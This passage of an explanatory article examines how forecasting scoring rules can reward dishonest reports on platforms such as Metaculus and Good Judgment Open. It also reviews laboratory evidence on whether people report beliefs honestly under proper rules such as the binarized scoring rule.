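Adding up the differences instead of averaging them removes her reason to skip such questions, but it also rewards her for answering questions she knows nothing about. Suppose two people report 20% and 60%, and she copies their average of 40%. If the event happens, she scores 0.64 and they average 0.60. If it doesn't, she scores 0.84 and they average 0.80. She gains 0.04 either way, because the quadratic rule is curved so that the average of different forecasts always scores higher than those forecasts do on average.

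Sempere and Lawsen suggest assigning forecasters the crowd's forecast on every question they skip, then averaging their scores over all the questions. A forecaster then gains nothing by copying the crowd, or by skipping a question on which she can improve on the crowd's forecast. One drawback is that forecasters get no extra reward for being first to forecast.

Scores that compare forecasters also discourage them from sharing what they know. Eight of the ten leading forecasters on Metaculus in 2021 had commented on fewer than 20% of the questions they answered, and one leading forecaster admitted to commenting less because it was better not to share. A dishonest forecaster could also improve her relative score by submitting bad forecasts from several fake accounts. Propriety does not prevent any of this, because it concerns only the forecast a person reports.

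### Questions that can end early

Many questions, such as whether the prime minister will leave office this year, can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Good Judgment Open, the public site of the forecasting company Good Judgment, scored such questions by averaging each forecaster's daily scores up to the day the question resolved. Sempere and Lawsen proved in 2021 that this rule is improper.

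In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. Otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no", and everyone can report 0% after the first two weeks. If the event happens, the forecast from those two weeks makes up her whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast counts for only 2/52 of the total. With a report of r for the first two weeks, her expected score is

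0.1 × [1 − (1−r)²] + 0.9 × [1 − (2/52)r²].

This is highest at a report of 74%, where it is 0.97, compared with 0.92 for an honest 10%.

The same reasoning works for any proper rule. If the "yes" score counts with weight a and the "no" score with weight b, a forecaster who believes p should report as if her belief were

ap/(ap + b(1−p)).

If a forecaster believes that an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and no chance of happening after that, her best first-day report is 88%. Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86% because their calculation uses 1 instead of 0.01 for the 1% chance.

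Sempere and Lawsen found early forecasts about the Thai prime minister's departure that looked too high in the way this rule would encourage. One question is weak evidence, since the forecasters may simply have been wrong, and Sempere and Lawsen don't think anyone exploited the rule deliberately. They also worried that the rule might have exaggerated the benefit of "extremizing", in which an organiser pushes the crowd's combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, but they guess the effect on the published results was small.

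Good Judgment replied that it already knew about the flaw. It said it had raised it during the government-funded tournament in which superforecasters first became known, but the other participants voted against correcting it. The company added that the private platform its superforecasters use has a proper scoring rule.

Dividing by the question's planned length instead of its actual length fixes the problem. In the example, the first two weeks then count for 2/52 of the total whether or not the event happens, so 10% is again the best report.

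Impatience can distort reports even when the score is proper. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) considers a forecaster who prefers earlier rewards to equal later ones. If a "yes" would be scored now and a "no" years later, she values the two scores differently, and the weighting formula applies again. If she believes the probability is 30% and values later points half as much as immediate ones, her best report is 46%. Sempere and Lawsen quote a successful forecaster who reasoned this way about a possible antitrust lawsuit. A "yes" would earn many points soon, and by the time a "no" arrived, the forecaster would probably no longer care. An organiser can remove this incentive by awarding the points on the same date whichever outcome occurs.

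### What the platforms use now

CSET-Foretell, one of the sites that Sempere and Lawsen examined, later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed. RAND's archive still ranks its forecasters by squared error relative to the crowd. According to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), members could skip questions, or quit one partway through and receive no scores for the remaining days.

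Metaculus has changed its rules more than once. Until late 2023, it ranked people by points that were proper but too generous. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that some questions gave points to everyone, even those who were as wrong as possible. A person who spent a second on each of a thousand questions could beat someone who spent an hour researching one. The site's founder, Anthony Aguirre, replied that a small reward for taking part produced more forecasts, which made the site more useful. Also, a lazy user's best strategy was to copy the crowd, which leaves the crowd's forecast unchanged.

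Metaculus now uses two main scores, both based on the logarithmic rule. The baseline score gives zero to a yes/no forecast of 50%. The peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's. Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so careless guessing no longer earns points on average, but copying the crowd's forecast still can. In the example of people who said 20% and 60%, a copied forecast of 40% earns about 14 peer points if the event happens and 6 if it doesn't. The site therefore hides the crowd's forecast for the first part of many tournament questions.

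Both scores are averages over the planned life of the question, with zeros before a member's first forecast and after an early resolution. In the site's example, a member waits a day, then forecasts 40%, 70% and 80% on a five-day question that resolves "yes", and earns 27 baseline points. The same forecasts would have earned 13 if the question had been due to stay open for ten days. Averaging over the planned life is the remedy that Sempere and Lawsen recommended, though members sometimes complain about small scores for correct forecasts.

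Since March 2024, each forecaster's share of a Metaculus tournament's prize money has been proportional to the square of her total peer score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Metaculus calls this "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Squaring rewards variation as well as a high average, so how close it comes to being proper depends on how many points a forecaster has. Suppose one yes/no question remains, she believes 70%, and everyone else has said 50%. If we ignore her effect on the other players' totals, these reports maximise her expected share:

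| Her total from other questions | Best report |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9%, the highest allowed |
| 500 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 72% |
| 5,000 | 70.4% |

A forecaster with a total of 5,000 has almost no reason to exaggerate, but one with a total of 100 does best to gamble everything on the last question, because her prize can't fall below zero.

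## Whether people report honestly under proper rules

A proper rule makes honest reporting optimal for a forecaster who maximises her expected points. Even without rivals or a leaderboard, a real forecaster may misreport because she dislikes risk, misunderstands the rule, or ignores the few cents that a small misreport costs her. Economists have tested for these problems in the laboratory, mostly with students and small sums of money.

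### Risk aversion

Suppose a client pays a forecaster $100 times her quadratic score, and she believes that an event has an 80% chance. An honest report pays her $96 if the event happens and $36 if it doesn't. If she is risk-averse, an extra dollar matters more to her when she has less, so she would give up part of the $96 to raise the $36. Economists represent this with a concave utility function, whose graph flattens as the amount of money grows. Here, her utility is the square root of the payment in dollars:

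| Report | Payment if it happens | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 | 8.660 |
| 70% | $91.00 | $51.00 | $83.00 | 9.060 |
| 74% | $93.24 | $45.24 | $83.64 | 9.070 |
| 80% | $96.00 | $36.00 | $84.00 | 9.038 |
| 90% | $99.00 | $19.00 | $83.00 | 8.832 |

Her best report is about 74%. Compared with reporting her true 80%, it costs her 36 cents on average but pays her $9.24 more if the event doesn't happen. At that report, she values an extra dollar about 0.7 times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, so she reports odds of 2.8 to 1 instead of her true odds of 4 to 1.

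Raising the payments can make this worse, because it gives her more risk to avoid as well as a larger reward for honesty. Suppose she has $100 of her own and her utility is the square root of her total money. Her best report is 79.6% if the most she can earn is $10, 77% if it is $100, and 74% if it is $1,000.

Risk aversion can even make honesty optimal under an improper rule. If the client pays her by the linear rule and her utility is the logarithm of the payment, then her expected utility from reporting r when she believes p is p ln r + (1−p) ln(1−r). This is her expected score under the logarithmic rule, so she does best by reporting p.

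### Linear and proper payments compared

Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, paid 48 Princeton students to forecast moves in a simple two-player game that other people had played earlier. A third of the students earned money under the linear rule, a third under the quadratic rule and a third under the logarithmic rule. Reports had to be between 10% and 90%.

| Rule | Average distance from 50% | Reports of 10% or 90% | Calibration slope |
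|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 19.4 points | 33.2% | −0.17 |
| Quadratic | 16.4 points | 19.6% | 0.30 |
| Logarithmic | 10.2 points | 2.5% | 0.31 |

The calibration slope measures how much the frequency of a move rose with its forecast probability. It is 1 for perfectly calibrated forecasts and 0 for forecasts with no information. The linear rule produced the most extreme reports, as theory predicts, and those reports did not predict the players' moves. But students exaggerated much less than the rule rewarded, since only a third of their reports reached the limits of 10% and 90%.

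The gap between the two proper rules is harder to explain. With the payments in this experiment, the square-root forecaster who believes 80% would report 74% under the quadratic rule and 73% under the logarithmic rule, so this kind of risk aversion explains very little of the gap. Perhaps the logarithmic rule's heavy penalties discouraged students from reporting confidently. We can't tell which group reported more honestly, because nobody knows what the students believed.

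### Paying in chances of a prize

In theory, a client can remove the effect of risk aversion by paying the forecaster in chances to win a fixed prize instead of in dollars. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2010) generalised earlier proposals of this kind. Once the outcome is known, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the forecaster wins the prize if her squared error is below that number. Her chance of winning is therefore her quadratic score, 1−(r−o)².

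If q is her overall chance of winning, her expected utility is

u(losing) + q[u(winning) − u(losing)].

This is an affine transformation of q, whatever her utility function, so she wants the largest possible q and gets it by reporting her belief. Attitudes to risk were irrelevant in the lottery contests of Witkowski and colleagues for the same reason. The argument also covers people who don't maximise expected utility, as long as they prefer a better chance of the prize to a worse one.

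Hossain and Okui tested the binarized rule on 153 students in Japan. They told each student how many balls of each colour an urn held and asked for the probability of an event such as drawing a red ball. After ten practice rounds, each student made one paid report under the binarized rule and one under the ordinary quadratic rule. The root-mean-square error was 10.3 percentage points under the binarized rule and 13.0 under the quadratic rule. This is a gap of 2.7 points. The paper describes the binarized reports as 8 points closer to the truth, but that figure is the square root of the difference between the two average squared errors. More risk-averse students tended to shade their reports towards 50% under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized rule, which fits the theory, although the evidence for this pattern was modest.

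In a second experiment, 62 students in Hong Kong estimated a company's earnings from ten analysts' forecasts. In theory, a risk-averse person should report the mean under either rule in this case, and the two rules performed about equally well.

### When people can see the incentives

Experimental economists came to favour the binarized rule, but outperforming the quadratic rule doesn't show that people report honestly under it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They told students in Pittsburgh the chance that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and then asked them to report that chance for a possible prize of $8. The instructions told everyone that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning, so a student only had to repeat the number on the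 screen. Danz and colleagues called any other report false.

Each student answered ten such questions. The groups, of about 60 students each, differed in what they learned about the payments:

| Information about payments | False reports, all questions | False reports, chance not 50% | Reports shifted towards 50%, chance not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Full details and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
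| A description without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Only that honesty pays | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Students with full details saw their chance of winning for each urn as they moved a slider. When the chance of red was 80%, an honest report gave them a 96% chance of winning if the urn was red and 36% if it was blue. Moving the report to 70% changed these to 91% and 51%, which lowered their overall chance from 84% to 83%. To see this, a student has to weight the 5-point loss by 80% and the 15-point gain by 20%. Without the weights, the move looks attractive because the gain is larger than the loss.

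Small misreports under the quadratic rule lose very little, and each percentage point of the chance of winning $8 is worth only 8 cents. But the false reports in the group with full details were off by 17 points on average. One student explained that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer had picked.

A fifth group knew at first only that honest reporting was in their interest, and after each round they saw the chances of winning that their reports had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues present this as further evidence of a pull towards the centre, but when the known chance wasn't 50%, most of the increase was in shifts towards the nearer extreme. These rose from 15.4% to 27.5% of reports, while shifts towards 50% rose from 3.1% to 8.7%. Perhaps seeing the more likely urn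 come up encouraged students to report more extreme chances.

### Behavioural incentive compatibility

Economists call a rule incentive-compatible if honesty is in a person's interest according to theory. Danz and colleagues argue that a rule should also be incentive-compatible in practice, and propose two minimum conditions:

- Telling people about the incentives should make them more honest.
- Most people who choose directly among the possible payments should choose the one that theory says is best for them.

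The binarized rule fails the first condition in the urn experiment. To test the second, the researchers offered 162 people the same payments as pairs of lottery tickets, one red and one blue, without asking for any forecast. Participants knew the chance that the red ticket would count. When that chance was 20%, about half chose a pair closer to the centre than the best one, and at most 30% chose the best pair. When it was 30%, at most 43% chose the best pair.

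The problem also occurs under other rules. With ordinary quadratic payments and chances other than 50%, Danz and colleagues found that 39.2% of reports were false among people who saw the details and 25.6% among those who didn't. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that details also increased false reports under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which draws a random percentage. If the draw is above the forecaster's report, she gets a lottery with that chance of winning, and otherwise she wins if the event happens. A ten-point misreport lowers her chance of winning by only half a percentage point, so the incentive is even weaker than under the binarized rule. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a later review by the same team (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular methods all fail in practice.

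These students may not have made a mistake. Someone who prefers a steady 75% chance to a gamble between 96% and 36% has a reason to report 50%, and explaining the rule won't change her mind. The calculator, which showed the overall chance of winning for any report, helps separate this preference from confusion. Danz and colleagues estimate from the differences between groups that about a quarter of the false reports came from failing to combine the two chances, and 37% from some other feature of the incentives. The rest would have occurred even without details of the incentives. These shares are rough, partly because the calculator mainly helped students who did well on a reasoning test. Measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who would misreport.

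Another objection is that repeating a number from a screen has little to do with forecasting. Danz and colleagues therefore also asked students for new probabilities after they had seen balls drawn from the selected urn. When students had full details, 33% of these reports were more than 15 points from the correct answer, compared with 25–28% in most other conditions. The effect was smaller than when students repeated a number, but in the same direction.

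They then repeated a 2007 study by Niederle and Vesterlund, which found that men enter competitions more often than women of equal ability, partly because the men are more confident. Among students told only that honest reporting was in their interest, men put their chance of winning 15 percentage points higher than women with similar results did. Among students who saw the payment details, the gap was 4 points and could easily have been due to chance. A researcher using reports from the second group would have wrongly concluded that confidence played no part in the difference in entry.

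There is still little independent evidence on the urn experiment. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the pull towards the centre, but they did so by reanalysing the original data. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to recruit 140 new participants but got 8, too few to draw a conclusion from.

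### Stakes and side bets

The students had no stake in which urn the computer picked beyond the payment for their reports, but real forecasters often stand to gain or lose money from the event itself. In *Eliciting beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2013) used theory and experiment to study how reports change when payments grow, when the forecaster has a stake in the event, and when she can hedge with another action. They found complex distortions in all three cases and concluded that proper rules may not recover true beliefs in ordinary economic settings.

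A stake in the event can distort a forecaster's report. Suppose the square-root forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance and already owns a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. The ticket makes an extra dollar worth less to her if the event happens, so her best report under the quadratic payments falls from 74% to 68%. If the ticket instead pays when the event doesn't happen, her best report rises to 82%.

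The binarized rule doesn't help. With a $100 prize and the first ticket, her best report is 62%, because the prize adds less utility when she already has $100 than when she has nothing. Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limitation and cite Karni and Safra's 1995 proof that no scoring rule can overcome it unless the client knows the forecaster's utility function.

If she can also bet on the event, her report may not reflect her belief at all. Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets for 60 cents that pay $1 if the event happens. If she reports 60% instead of 80%, the quadratic rule pays her $84 if it happens and $64 if it doesn't. She can then spend $18 on 30 tickets, which changes her totals to $96 and $46. Reporting 80% honestly would have paid $96 and $36, so she gets the same amount if the event happens and $10 more if it doesn't. If she can buy and sell as many tickets as she likes at one price,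 her best plan under any strictly proper rule is to report that price and use the tickets to bet on her belief.

Palfrey and Wang found a pattern that may reflect such problems. The original players had forecast each other's moves while earning money from the game itself, and their forecasts had almost no relation to what happened. Outside observers paid by proper rules did somewhat better. But the players came from a different university than the observers and had slightly different instructions, so their stake in the game may not explain the difference.

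### Telling people only that honesty pays

The group that knew the least about the payments reported most honestly in the urn experiment. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about recommending that experimenters give participants so little information, since incentives are meant to encourage truthful reports. The participants didn't seem to mind, as only one of the 60 students in that group asked to see the payment details afterwards.

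*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, calls this approach "the intimidation method". It cites a 2011 experiment in which people judged the quality of content more accurately after such an assurance than under proper scoring. The review also says the ethics of the method need more attention. The assurance may be false, because some schemes for questions without a checkable answer reward honesty only if everyone else is honest too.

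Under the binarized rule, the assurance is true for anyone who wants the best chance of winning and has no stake in the event. It can be false when people forecast the results of their own choices, as with the quiz player who does best by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) studies when an experimenter can reward the forecast without distorting the choice. In those cases, she can truthfully tell participants that they do best by making the choice they think best and reporting their belief honestly.

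Keeping the details from people is also hard to sustain. The fifth group became less honest within a few rounds of seeing its results. Forecasting platforms constantly show their members scores, so the approach suits a one-off survey better than a tournament.

### Do payments improve the answers?

An experimenter can also pay a flat fee and ask people for their beliefs. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), by Burdea and Woon, compared this with the binarized rule and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. When participants had to report probabilities that the experimenters had given them, average accuracy was the same under all three. The flat fee took the least time, and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method was the hardest to understand. But less educated participants were more accurate under the two more complicated methods, perhaps because the payments made them try harder.

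*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, a later comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, found that the two incentive-compatible methods required significantly more mental effort than unpaid questions. According to a summary, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the theoretical advantages of these two methods didn't always lead to better data.

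Payments seem more useful when people have to work out what they believe. Rholes, Wabitsch and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which some participants earned more for accurate inflation forecasts. The payments reduced the forecasts' upward bias by 3.4 percentage points and disagreement between participants by a third. An urn experiment would not reveal this benefit, because reading a probability from a screen takes no research. The trial doesn't show that the payments made anyone more honest, because the forecasts could also have improved if participants thought harder.

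### Asking for less precision

Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions with larger and more obvious rewards for the right answer, because small misreports cost so little under the usual strictly proper rules. A client who only needs to know whether a forecaster's probability is above 30% can offer her a choice between $8 if the event happens and a lottery with a 30% chance of $8. If she believes the probability is 20%, choosing the first option lowers her chance of winning by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 80 cents, compared with 8 cents for a ten-point misreport under the binarized rule. The client could raise the prize instead, but the urn experiments always used $8, so they don't show whether a larger prize would make people more honest.

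The choice between two bets is a threshold rule, so it is proper but not strictly proper. It also spares the forecaster from combining two chances in her head. Eyting and Schmidt (2021) tested a simplification that keeps more detail, asking people for several point predictions of a number instead of probabilities for fixed ranges. Their method reveals a whole distribution, and participants found it faster and easier.

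Research on gender and competition offers some evidence for asking coarser questions. Niederle and Vesterlund originally asked people only to guess their rank in a group of four, and paid $1 for a correct guess. The answers showed a gender gap in confidence. The same gap appeared under the binarized rule when people weren't given the rule's details, but was hidden when they were. Danz and colleagues cite a newer study of 263 people that used the rank question and again found women much less likely than men to say they had come first. But the rank question loses detail, because someone who is 40% sure of coming first and someone who is 90% sure may both guess "first".
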